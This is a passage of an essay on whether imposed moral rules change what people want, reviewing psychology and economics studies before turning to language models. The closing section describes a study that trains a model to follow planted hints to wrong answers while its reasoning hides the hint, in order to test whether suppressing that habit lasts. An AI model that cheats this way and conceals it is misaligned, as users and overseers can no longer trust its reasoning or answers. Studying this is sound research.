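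*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for these failures. The researchers combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants. They compared experiments in which others could see what participants did with experiments in which nobody could, and corrected for unpublished results. The effects below are in standard deviations.

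| Was anybody watching? | Participants | Effect before correction | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others present, but not clearly watching | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

If licensing needs an audience, online experiments will usually miss it. But the corrected effect of 0.51 comes from only 11 comparisons, and plausible values range from 0 to 0.79. Studies with an audience may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not record. Xiao and colleagues doubt that the lack of an audience alone explains their own results, since it would not explain why one scenario produced no effect and the other produced a reversed effect.

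The remaining effect may be moderate when someone is watching, and is about zero when nobody is. If the effect of being watched is real, people with a good reputation feel they can behave a little worse in front of others without losing it, which is a way of managing what other people think. Rotella and colleagues call the evidence on self-image inconclusive because few experiments have tested it directly, but people generally do not seem to use their good deeds to excuse bad ones to themselves.

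For parents, moral consistency may matter more. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016) suggests that people are more likely to keep behaving well when they connect what they did with their values, and more likely to slacken when they think concretely about what they accomplished. If so, parents would do better to talk to the boy about why he let his sister go first than to count his kind acts. But this advice comes from the same literature that has replicated badly.

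### What one choice cannot show

None of these experiments shows that a moral rule created the motive the experiment detected. The students may have felt uneasy around disabled people long before anyone taught them to be considerate. A rule can give people a reason to hide such a feeling without having created or refined it. To test whether the rule caused the concealment, researchers would need a similar group who had never learned it. If the rule was the cause, people in that group should avoid the disabled person just as often whether or not they had an excuse.

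The experiments also can't show whether a rule has weakened a desire. Students give up nothing by choosing the other film, so even a slight reluctance to sit beside a disabled person could decide where they sit. A student whose upbringing had removed most of his reluctance might take the same seat as one whose upbringing had removed none. To tell them apart, we would have to make the other seat less appealing, for example by showing a duller film there, and see how much boredom each student would accept to avoid sitting beside the disabled person.

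Researchers also choose to study motives they expect to find. Catching people hiding a wish to avoid someone or to take the better task doesn't show that moral rules never change what people want. Showing that would require evidence about the same people over time. Suppose the boy's parents give him a game with only two controllers when a friend visits, so he has a perfect excuse to leave his sister out. At six, he uses it every time. If at ten he suggests taking turns, even when his parents are out, he is no longer using the excuse to act on a wish to exclude her.

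## When does an imposed rule become one's own?

If the boy starts to include his sister even when he has an excuse not to, the way his parents imposed their rule may be part of the reason. Psychologists who study internalisation tend to advise parents to use no more pressure than necessary, explain the rule, and build a relationship in which the child trusts them. Explaining rules has the best experimental support, though the experiments are short. The evidence for light pressure comes mainly from famous experiments with toys, and the evidence for trust comes mainly from observations of families, where it is hard to tell what causes what.

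### The forbidden toy

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested 22 children aged about four at Harvard's preschool. An experimenter the children knew well showed each child five toys. For every pair of toys, he asked which one the child would rather play with, and he ranked the toys from the answers. Then he put the child's second favourite on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes.

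In the mild version, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the forbidden toy. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and half started with the mild one. No child played with the forbidden toy either time. When the experimenter came back, he let the child play with all the toys, including the forbidden one, and repeated his questions.

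| | Toy rose in the ranking | No change | Toy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (the same 22) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat (11 of them) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The last row comes from a later session in which the experimenter took the toy away instead of forbidding it. The toy rose in the rankings about as often as it had after the severe threat, perhaps because he had drawn attention to it or because the children had grown tired of the other four. So the severe threat itself probably didn't make the toy more attractive. The mild threat was unusual because it lowered the toy's ranking for some children when everything else about the session was pushing it up.

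Some children might have said they no longer wanted the toy just to please the experimenter. But they had more reason to please him after the severe threat, and none of them ranked the toy lower then. A bigger weakness is that most of the children didn't like the toy less even after the mild threat. At the start of the second session, the toy ranked below its original place for five of the 11 children who had first heard the mild threat and two of the 11 who had first heard the severe one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Aronson and Carlsmith thought a lasting change would take consistently mild threats over a long period.

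Jonathan Freedman looked for a lasting effect on behaviour in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He told boys aged about seven to ten that it was wrong to play with a battery-powered robot, by far the best toy in the room. He told some of them that he would also be very angry and would have to do something about it. Nearly all the boys left the robot alone. Several weeks later, a different experimenter let them play with whatever they liked. About a third of the boys who had only been told it was wrong played with the robot, compared with at least two-thirds of those who had also been threatened with Freedman's anger. When Freedman had stayed in the room during the first session, so that the boys had no real chance to disobey, the added threat made little difference later.

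This is a version of the removal test, and the boys who had heard the mild threat did better on it. But we don't know that they had stopped wanting the robot. They may have wanted it as much as ever but remembered that playing with it was wrong, while the other boys remembered an angry man who was no longer there.

Mark Lepper came closer to testing transfer in *Dissonance, Self-Perception, and Honesty in Children* (1973). His second-graders, about seven or eight years old, first resisted a forbidden toy after a mild or a severe threat. About three weeks later, in a seemingly unrelated session, they played a game in which they could win a prize only by lying about their score. Those given the mild threat cheated less than those given the severe one. Nobody had mentioned cheating in the first session, so the effect of the threat extended beyond the toy.

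In *Attentional Mechanisms in Children's Devaluation of a Forbidden Activity* (1973), Zanna, Lepper and Abelson replicated the original effect in an experiment with young children. After a mild threat, the children liked the forbidden toy even less if something drew their attention to it while they were resisting it. These results are encouraging, but they all come from small experiments more than fifty years old.

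### Dissonance or self-perception?

Aronson and Carlsmith designed their experiment to test the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger had proposed in 1957. The theory holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and try to reduce the discomfort by changing one of them. A child who thinks "I want that tank" and "I am not playing with that tank" can resolve the conflict by remembering a terrible threat. If the threat was mild, he needs another justification, and he can find one by deciding that the tank isn't much good.

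Festinger and Carlsmith proposed that the amount of dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D stands for everything that conflicts with what the person did and C for everything that supports it. In an invented example, the tank's appeal counts for 4, a mild threat for 1 and a severe threat for 12. The child's dissonance is 4/5, or 0.8, after the mild threat, but only 4/16, or 0.25, after the severe one. If he then persuades himself that the tank is dull, and its appeal drops to 1, his dissonance after the mild threat falls to 1/2, or 0.5.

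On this theory, dissonance is greatest when a threat is only just strong enough to work, so the boy's parents would risk making theirs too mild. If he hits his sister anyway, he has a different conflict, which he may resolve by deciding that she deserved it.

Another American psychologist, Daryl Bem, thought no discomfort was necessary. His self-perception theory holds that people work out what they think and feel partly by watching what they do, much as an observer would. A child who leaves the tank alone after a severe threat can attribute this to the threat, but after a mild one he infers that he doesn't want the tank very much. A textbook chapter, *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, presents Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment as an example of self-perception, so the same result can easily fit either theory.

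Lepper's result is easier to explain by self-perception. A child who concludes that he is the sort of child who does as he should has a reason to be honest in a different game, whereas a child who decides that a toy tank is dull does not. A dissonance theorist could reply that children also justify their restraint by deciding that being good is important.

On either theory, the child's belief about his desire changes first, and that belief could be false. The boy could decide that he doesn't care about teasing his sister, then discover that he does the next time she annoys him. Dissonance in particular looks rather like the self-deception that interested Nietzsche, because the child talks himself out of a desire that is uncomfortable to admit. The difference is that if he ends up not wanting the old satisfaction, he has no reason to seek it elsewhere. To find out whether he still wants it,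 we would have to offer him another toy that did the same things as the tank.

### What happened when 39 laboratories tested dissonance

Both theories assume that people change their attitudes more when they can't attribute their behaviour to outside pressure. Psychologists have usually tested this by having adults write an essay they disagree with, a method called induced compliance. Some participants are told they are free to refuse, and others are simply told to write it. *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* reported in 1967 that a small payment changed people's attitudes through dissonance only if they could still refuse after learning the amount. If they learned the amount after committing, a larger payment changed their attitudes more.

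*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test so far, with 4,898 students recruited by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The study it was based on had ten people in each group and reported a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. In most of the laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. One group was told that they were free to refuse, and the other was simply told to write. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies. Some students had given their opinion of the fee increase in an earlier session, so the researchers could measure how much it had changed.

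| | Free to refuse, argued for the policy | Told to argue for the policy | Free to refuse, wrote about something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Average change in favour of the policy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

Students who felt freer to refuse did not change their minds more. Those who argued for the policy became about half a point more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else, but they still disliked it. The group that was free to refuse rated it 2.60 out of 9 on average.

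Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that even the students who were told to write felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues reply in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that nine earlier studies reported even higher feelings of freedom in the equivalent group and still claimed to support the theory. Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues respond that people with strong opinions may be both harder to persuade and more likely to feel pressured into writing. They agree that the replication doesn't disprove dissonance theory, because it tested only one kind of experiment.

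Students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than the others, as dissonance theory predicts and self-perception theory does not. But the more uncomfortable they felt, the less they favoured the policy afterwards, which is hard to explain if they changed their opinions to relieve the discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues consider a simpler explanation, that the students persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

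Aronson and Carlsmith may still be right about four-year-olds, because the students, unlike the children, were not threatened, and they did something they disagreed with rather than refraining from something they wanted. But the usual explanation of the toy experiments now has much less support, and self-perception theory has the same problem, since it also predicts that freedom to refuse should matter. If the students did persuade themselves, the boy's parents might achieve more by asking him why his sister hates being hit than by adjusting the severity of their threats.

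### From pocket money to principle

In self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, internalisation is a matter of degree. A person can follow the same rule for reasons that are more or less his own, and Deci and Ryan arrange these reasons on a scale. The scale would apply to the rule against hitting as follows.

| Stage | Why the boy doesn't hit his sister | What might make him start again |
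|---|---|---|
| External control | He would lose his pocket money | His parents go out |
| Introjection | He would feel ashamed of himself | He finds an excuse that keeps the shame away |
| Identification | He thinks it matters that she isn't hurt | Somebody convinces him that it does her no harm |
| Integration | Sparing her fits with how he wants to treat everyone | Much else that he cares about would have to change |

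A child need not go through these stages in order. If his parents explain the rule well, he may see its point from the start. Many children probably obey for several of these reasons at once. Introjection is easy to mistake for success because the child behaves well even when he is alone. The only signs his parents notice may be that he is tense about the rule or furious with anyone who points out a lapse.

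The scale measures why he keeps the rule, not whether he still wants to break it. At the stage of integration, he might still want to hit his sister every time she sings, and gladly stop himself. Aristotle would call him self-controlled, not temperate. But if he has come to care about her not being hurt for its own sake, the rule has given him a new desire, which is enough for the reshaping claim even though the old desire remains.

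Ryan and Connell (1989), in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, asked schoolchildren to rate reasons for doing things such as their homework. Children who endorsed one reason tended to endorse those close to it on the scale, as the theory predicts. Children who gave introjected reasons tended to be more anxious. However, a questionnaire can only record the reasons a child is aware of. A boy who enjoys seeing his sister humiliated but believes he acts for her own good would report identification.

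### Giving reasons

In *Facilitating Internalization* (1994), Deci, Eghrari, Patrick and colleagues tested how to move people along the scale. They gave students a very dull task, pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a screen. They varied whether students heard a reason for doing it, whether the experimenter acknowledged that it was boring, and whether the instructions stressed choice rather than obligation, and they tested every combination. Then they left each student alone with the task and something else to do.

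Students who had received at least two of the three kinds of support did more of the task when they were free to stop than students who had received less. Those in the first group who continued longest also tended to say that they found the task worthwhile and felt they had chosen it. In the group with less support, those who continued longest tended to say the opposite. Deci and his colleagues took this as a sign of introjection, since these students seemed to carry on because they felt they ought to. The experiment is good at separating obedience from endorsement, but watching dots is very different from a moral choice such as sparing a sister.

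Koestner, Ryan, Bernieri and colleagues tested something closer to a household rule in *Setting Limits on Children's Behavior* (1984). They had 44 first- and second-graders paint a picture, and told some of them to keep the paints and paper tidy. The experimenter stressed to one group what they must do and that they should be good. He set the same limits for another group, but explained them and acknowledged that slopping paint around can be fun. The first group later spent less of their free time painting than the second, and their pictures were less creative. The second group did about as well as children who had no rules. So a rule need not spoil an activity for a child, but the experiment doesn't show that any of the children came to like being tidy.

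The content of a reason probably matters too. In *Reasoning, Prohibitions, and Motivations for Compliance* (1983), Kuczynski gave nine- and ten-year-olds an instruction with no reason, with a reason about the consequences for themselves, or with one about the consequences for somebody else. Children given the reason about somebody else followed the instruction best once the adult had left. We would expect this if reasons work by connecting a rule with something the child already cares about, as Mencius connected a king's duty with his pity for an ox. Unlike "you'll be sorry", "she cries when you do that" gives the boy a reason that still applies when his parents go out.

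### Messages against prejudice

In *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages* (2011), Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht tested whether the wrong kind of message against prejudice could increase it. In their first experiment, about a hundred non-Black students read one of two leaflets on reducing prejudice, or a neutral text. The first leaflet told them that society required them not to be prejudiced. The second stressed that it was their own choice, and gave reasons why they might personally value being open-minded. The students then answered a questionnaire measuring prejudice against Black people. Those who had read the first leaflet scored higher than the neutral group, and those who had read the second scored lower.

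The second experiment replaced the leaflets with questions that led students to think about either pressure or personal reasons. The pattern was similar, and it also appeared in a reaction-time test of associations that people may not want to report.

If the result is right, a school could increase prejudice by ordering its pupils not to be prejudiced. The result fits Kelman's comic-book experiment, in which the pupils he pressed hardest changed their attitudes least. But each of the prejudice experiments had only about 35 people per group, and the researchers measured prejudice within minutes. The students who read the controlling leaflet may have answered defiantly because they were annoyed. That reaction, called reactance, might well have worn off by the evening. Their answers don't show that they now wanted to treat anybody worse.

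A much larger experiment on a different subject gives less reason to expect large effects from wording. In *A Global Experiment on Motivating Social Distancing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), Legate, Nguyen, Weinstein and colleagues tested 25,718 people in 89 countries. Some read a message that shamed and pressured them to keep their distance from others, some read one that appealed to their own choice and values, and some read neither. The pressuring message made people more likely to cite guilt, shame and fear of other people's opinions as their reasons. But the gentler message did not make them more likely to cite their own values, and neither message changed what they said they would do. Although the experiment took place early in the pandemic, in 2020, most people had probably already heard a great deal about social distancing, so one more message may have had little chance of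 influencing them.

It seems easier to push people towards introjection with a few sentences than to give them a value that way. I expect this pattern to trouble a parent most.

### Obeying willingly

The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska studied whether and how small children obey. In *Mother-Child Mutually Positive Affect, the Quality of Child Compliance to Requests and Prohibitions, and Maternal Control* (1995), she and Nazan Aksan watched 103 mothers with their children, who were about two to three and a half years old. The mothers asked their children to put away some toys and told them not to touch some especially attractive ones on a shelf.

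Kochanska distinguishes two ways of obeying. In committed compliance, a child told to put away toys takes up the task as if it were his own and goes from one toy to the next without reminders. In situational compliance, he cooperates without enthusiasm and stops when his mother stops prompting him. He might put away the same number of toys in five minutes either way.

When the researchers left the children alone with the forbidden toys, those who had shown more committed compliance were less likely to touch them. Situational compliance did not predict this. Committed compliance was also more common in parent-child pairs who were often happy together. Kochanska thinks a child who has a warm and responsive relationship with a parent becomes eager to cooperate and gradually adopts the parent's standards.

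*The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months of age. At every age, the children showed more committed compliance, or eager obedience, when their mothers told them not to touch something than when they asked them to keep doing something dull. Prohibitions may therefore be easier for a small child to adopt than positive duties, which would count against the view that prohibitions produce only resentment or disguise. But the children may have obeyed eagerly because they wanted to please their mothers. A two-year-old who shakes his head at a forbidden shelf of toys and says "no, no" has learned his mother's rule, but he may have no opinion of his own about the toys.

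### Who is shaping whom?

Even if warm parents have more conscientious children, their warmth may not be the cause. Parents and children share genes, so a calm mother may have a calm child partly because of the genes she passed on. Some children are also easier to be gentle with. If a child stops when first asked quietly, his parents never need to raise their voices, and a researcher who visits the family will see light pressure and good behaviour together.

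Kochanska's 2001 study found that more fearful children showed more committed compliance with prohibitions. This suggests that inherited temperament plays a part, though the study could not separate genes from upbringing. Her *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (1997) found that gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience later among fearful toddlers. Among fearless toddlers it made little difference, and a secure, responsive relationship with the mother was the better predictor. A mild threat may be enough to make a timid child think about what he has done, while a bold child may barely notice it.

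There is direct evidence that children affect how adults treat them. Anderson, Lytton and Romney (1986), in *Mothers' Interactions With Normal and Conduct-Disordered Boys*, had mothers spend time with their own son and with other people's sons. Some of the boys had serious behaviour problems. All the mothers, including those whose own sons were well behaved, gave more commands to the difficult boys and were more negative with them. In *The Developmental Interface Between Nature and Nurture* (1996), Ge, Conger, Cadoret and colleagues studied adopted children. Those whose biological parents had a history of antisocial behaviour or addiction tended to receive harsher discipline from their adoptive parents, who were genetically unrelated to them. Most likely, these children inherited a tendency to be difficult and their adoptive parents reacted to it.

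Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random which parents will behave differently. In *Maternal Responsiveness and Subsequent Child Compliance* (1985), Parpal and Maccoby taught some mothers of three- and four-year-olds to let the child lead during play. When these mothers later asked their children to tidy up, the children obeyed more than children whose mothers had played with them as usual. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, the children's temperaments can't easily explain the difference. But the result shows only that children are readier to do what their mother asks after she has spent time doing what they want. Parpal and Maccoby did not test whether the children would have tidied up with nobody there to ask them.

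## Do imposed values last when the enforcer leaves?

Parents impose moral rules, and so do schools, employers, courts and governments. Sometimes these institutions lose their power or drop a rule, which lets researchers apply the removal test to many people at once.

A value can persist where a rule used to apply without transferring to situations the rule never covered. A driver may keep braking at a bend years after the council removed the speed camera, but speed everywhere else. The children in Lepper's study cheated less in a new game three weeks after resisting a toy, which shows some persistence and some transfer. Most studies test only one of the two.

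### A fine for lateness

In 1998, parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, had to collect their children by four o'clock. When they came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) whenever a parent came more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, these centres dropped the fine without explanation.

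| Late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The fine more than doubled lateness, and removing it did not bring lateness back to its old level. One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that parents may have thought of the teacher as a kind person whose patience they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. This doesn't explain why parents still came late once the service was free again, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm: "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

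The other explanation is that fear, rather than conscience, had kept parents on time. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel the child. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data can't rule out either explanation. Researchers could test the two by assuring parents at some centres that they would never face any penalty for lateness. If parents had only been afraid, this should make them late about as often as the fine did.

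On both explanations, parents had probably always wanted an extra quarter of an hour, and the fine removed something that had stopped them from taking it. If what had stopped them was consideration for the teacher, a sanction can weaken a moral motive within weeks, and removing the sanction may not restore it. Similarly, if the boy's parents charge him fifty pence each time he hits his sister, he may conclude that fifty pence is a fair price for hitting her.

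The study covered only ten centres and a minor offence, and it ended four weeks after the fine did. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. *Is a Fine Still a Price* adapts the study into online surveys about hypothetical versions of the situation. This makes it easier to vary the details, but people may behave differently when they only imagine keeping a teacher waiting.

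### Diplomats and parking tickets

Until 2002, diplomatic immunity kept New York from enforcing parking fines against United Nations diplomats. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) compares diplomats from many countries who drove on the same streets and could all ignore their tickets. Those from countries that surveys rated as more corrupt ran up significantly more unpaid violations. From 2002 the authorities could confiscate offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations dropped sharply.

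Diplomats from less corrupt countries had left behind the police and courts that enforced the rules at home, yet they seem to have kept most of their restraint. *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of Fisman and Miguel's paper, reports that the differences between countries persisted over time. This is better evidence of lasting norms than the day-care study, although a diplomat might still have feared a reprimand from his own foreign ministry. Corrupt governments may also give diplomatic posts to well-connected people who would park illegally whatever country they came from.

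The earlier version also found more violations among diplomats from countries where the United States was less popular. So diplomats' parking may have depended on their opinion of the United States as well as their respect for rules in general.

The drop in 2002 shows that a sanction can change behaviour quickly, but not that it changed anyone's values. Losing a number plate is more serious than paying 10 shekels, and the diplomats with the most tickets may have had few scruples for a sanction to undermine. The study also doesn't show what the law-abiding diplomats wanted. One may have parked legally without being tempted to do otherwise, while another, whom Aristotle would call self-controlled, wanted to leave his car by a fire hydrant but kept driving until he found a legal space.

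### Are honest children honest everywhere?

In the 1920s the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In some tests, pupils marked their own work after the researchers had secretly recorded their answers. In others, they reported their own athletic results or handed back coins they had used in a puzzle. A child who cheated in one test was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, as the correlations between single tests were mostly about 0.2 to 0.3. If honesty were a single trait, the children should have behaved more consistently.

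A child can know that cheating is wrong and still want the better mark. Hartshorne and May's *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1927) examined how children's moral standards related to their conduct. In the volumes they published between 1928 and 1930, they concluded that honesty depends heavily on the situation, and that urging children to be honest doesn't necessarily affect what they do.

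Later researchers objected that one test is a poor measure of anyone's honesty. A child may hand back the coins because he is in a hurry, or copy an answer because his friend has just done so. Such accidents tend to cancel out when we add up many tests. If the average correlation between single tests is *r*, the expected correlation between the total of *k* tests and the total of *k* similar ones is

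*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.2, this gives 0.2 for one test, 0.56 for five and 0.83 for twenty. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed some of Hartshorne and May's data and found a modest general tendency towards honesty across the tests.

Single choices remain hard to predict, though. With *r* at 0.2, the total of twenty tests has an expected correlation of only about 0.41 with one new test. A mother who has watched her daughter in twenty situations can form a fair idea of how honest the girl usually is, but she can't predict nearly as well whether the girl will cheat on Friday's spelling test. If children fully transferred rules from one setting to another, the correlations between single tests should have been higher.

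The tests measured behaviour, and what we can infer from it about a child's desires depends on what tempts him. A boy who doesn't care about spelling has no reason to cheat at it, but he may badly want the coins. He could care equally about honesty in both cases and still steal. Hartshorne and May also didn't assign children to different kinds of moral training, so their results show how consistent children's honesty was across situations, but not what produced it.

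### Learning to cooperate in twenty minutes

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) assigned people to different rules, then took the rules away to test whether their effects carried over. In the first experiment, 96 people played a series of prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 4 units, and if neither did, each earned 1. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5 units under one set of rules and 6 under the other, while the cooperator earned nothing.

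The same pair was also more likely to play another round under the first set of rules (7/8) than under the second (1/8). Suppose a player's partner will cooperate until the player defects, and never afterwards. Under the first rules, a player who defects gains 1 unit now but loses 3 in each later round. He can expect seven more rounds, so his later losses average 21 units. Under the second rules, he gains 2 units now and can expect only a seventh of a round more, so his later losses average about 0.43 units. As the researchers intended, most people learned to cooperate under the first rules and to defect under the second.

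Everyone then played anonymous one-off games in which cooperation had no future reward. In one of these, the dictator game, people who had played under the cooperative rules gave away 22.7 per cent of their money on average, compared with 9.5 per cent for the others. The researchers had adjusted the starting sums so that the more generous group hadn't earned more beforehand. In an online version with 237 Americans, the figures were 27.4 and 16.5 per cent. The recipients in that version had taken no part in the earlier games, so the givers weren't repaying anyone who had cooperated with them. In another experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative games also spent more of their own money to punish selfishness towards others.

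These results are more direct evidence about desire than parking tickets are, because a dictator gets nothing back from an anonymous stranger. Peysakhovich and Rand think the rules changed people's preferences, though they can't completely rule out a change in beliefs about how generous other people are.

The researchers' own data suggest the change may not have gone very deep. They measured how far people rely on intuition by giving them three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The earlier games clearly affected the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but had no clear effect on the 31 who got them all right. If the games had made people care about strangers, we wouldn't expect the effect to disappear among those who stop to think. Many players may just have carried on with a habit that had been paying off. Aristotle thought good character begins with habits, but he would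 want to know whether these people had come to enjoy giving.

The experiment also had no group that played under neither set of rules, so it can't show whether the cooperative rules made people more generous, the other rules made them meaner, or both. It didn't test how long the effect lasts, either. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two experiments in which the rules stopped supporting cooperation partway through. Cooperation then declined and soon stopped almost entirely. They also cite conflicting results. For example, Iris Bohnet and Yael Baytelman found that adding punishment, communication or a fixed number of repeated rounds to a trust game mainly changed what people expected of one another. If anything, these additions weakened the trust that didn't depend on incentives.

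### The Kuba Kingdom

In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) looked for evidence over centuries in the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An outsider called Shyaam formed the kingdom in the early seventeenth century by uniting villages and small chieftaincies. It had taxes, police, juries and several levels of appeal court. The Lele, who lived across the Kasai river, never had a central state.

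The Lele had migrated to the region about two centuries earlier with the central Kuba, the groups at the core of the kingdom. The two peoples speak related languages and trace their descent to the same mythical ancestor, Woot. Lowes and colleagues argue that the rivers determined which villages the kingdom absorbed, so people on both sides probably held similar values beforehand. If so, the state may have caused the differences between their descendants.

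The researchers tested 499 people in 2013 and 2014, 80 of them Kuba. All lived in Kananga, a city outside the old kingdom, so present-day policing could not easily explain differences between the groups. The closest comparison was between 61 central Kuba and 44 Lele.

Each person sat alone in a tent with thirty banknotes, worth two or three days' wages, to divide with someone else or with the provincial government. For each note, they silently assigned one colour to themselves and the other to the other party, then rolled a die with three black and three white faces to decide who got it. Nobody could catch a cheat, because only the player knew which colour stood for whom. But honest players would give away half the money on average, or 1,500 francs.

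People gave away only 1,002 francs on average. The Kuba gave 112 francs less than everyone else, and the central Kuba gave 141 less than the Lele, or 165 less after adjusting for age, sex and the year of the survey. So every group cheated a good deal, and Kuba descent accounts for only part of the cheating. In another game, players could pocket notes they were supposed to divide. Ten per cent of the Kuba (only about 8 people) did so at least once, compared with 3.8 per cent of the others (only about 16).

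Another game helps to explain this behaviour. When people could legitimately keep as much money as they liked, the Kuba gave away about as much as the others. So they don't seem to have been greedier or less concerned about the recipients. More likely, they minded breaking a rule less.

### Why would good courts weaken honesty?

Lowes and colleagues explain the result with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini. In the model, parents can put effort into teaching their children to dislike cheating, but they care only about how the children behave. To use invented figures, a badly taught child might steal ten times without courts and three times with them, while a well taught child would steal twice either way. Teaching then prevents eight thefts without courts but only one with them, so parents have less reason to teach when there are courts. Over generations, people may come to mind cheating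 less, even though the courts keep order.

The researchers also asked people which of eleven qualities were especially important to teach children. Four of these related to following rules: obedience, responsibility, respect for others and unselfishness. The central Kuba chose a share of these four that was 16 percentage points lower than the Lele's. For qualities such as imagination and independence, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. This pattern is what the model predicts, but a survey of people today can't show that courts changed how their ancestors raised children.

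Resentment of the state probably doesn't explain the cheating, because the difference also appeared among the Bushong, the group at the centre of Kuba government. It remained after the researchers adjusted for income, trust in foreign institutions and colonial investment. However, they studied only one kingdom, and other events on one side of the river over four centuries could also explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge that comparisons between countries have linked better institutions with more desirable values, but suggest this may be partly because people who already respect rules build better states.

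### Can both results be right?

Peysakhovich and Rand found that rules supporting cooperation made people more generous, while Lowes and colleagues found that a strong state left people less honest. The results don't directly conflict, because the first experiment measured generosity and the Kuba were no less generous than their neighbours. But if good institutions instilled lasting generosity, we might expect the Kuba to give more than the Lele, but they didn't.

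One possible reason is that the two studies examined different ways rules can shape values. The people in the laboratory had just practised cooperating themselves. The Kuba in Kananga lived far from the kingdom's courts, and could only learn through their parents what earlier generations had learned under those courts. Good institutions might make people more cooperative but less careful to teach their children why they should cooperate. The children could then behave well while the institutions lasted, and worse afterwards.

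The groups used for comparison also differed. The people who learned to defect in the laboratory rarely met the same partner for long. The Lele had no state, but they lived in small villages where someone who cheated a neighbour would meet him again the next day, so their lives may have been more like the cooperative games in that respect. However, the anthropologist Mary Douglas reported more quarrels and violence among the Lele than among the Kuba, so village life did not reliably prevent conflict.

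The kind of enforcement might also matter, since players in the repeated games kept one another in line while the Kuba had judges and police. But central enforcement doesn't always undermine generosity, at least in the short term. In later laboratory experiments, people also gave more after playing under a central authority that punished selfishness than after playing without punishment.

An experiment could test the role of teaching by having each group of players train the next. Some chains of groups would play under strict enforcement and others under none, but the final group in every chain would play without enforcement. If Tabellini's model is right, teachers under strict enforcement should spend less time explaining why cheating is wrong, and the final groups in their chains should cheat more than those in the other chains. If habits of cooperation pass easily from one group to the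 next, they should cheat less.

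## Do values trained into language models last and generalise?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Researchers can copy the weights, train each copy differently, and measure how the copies behave before, during and after training. This is close to bringing up the same child twice under different rules, which nobody can do. It also avoids the effects of shared genes and difficult temperaments, which make studies of families so hard to interpret.

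In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further, usually on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People disagree about whether language models have desires. A model might have some if a desire is only a disposition to act, but if desire requires pleasure, the model would also have to feel something, and researchers have no agreed way to test that. They can measure a model's dispositions, meaning how likely it is to behave a certain way in given circumstances. When they report suppressing a behaviour, they mean that training has made it rare. Unlike suppression in a person, this doesn't imply that a desire remains.

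### Removing a habit of cheating

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a suppressed behaviour returns. The team first taught models to cheat by fine-tuning them on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four-fifths of which began with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a senior researcher at MIT had given the answer as E. In the sample answers, the reasoning broke off to mention the hint, resumed as if nothing had happened, and ended with the wrong answer. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, switched to the hinted answer on 70.3 per cent of the questions it got right without a hint, compared with 26.1 per cent for the original model.

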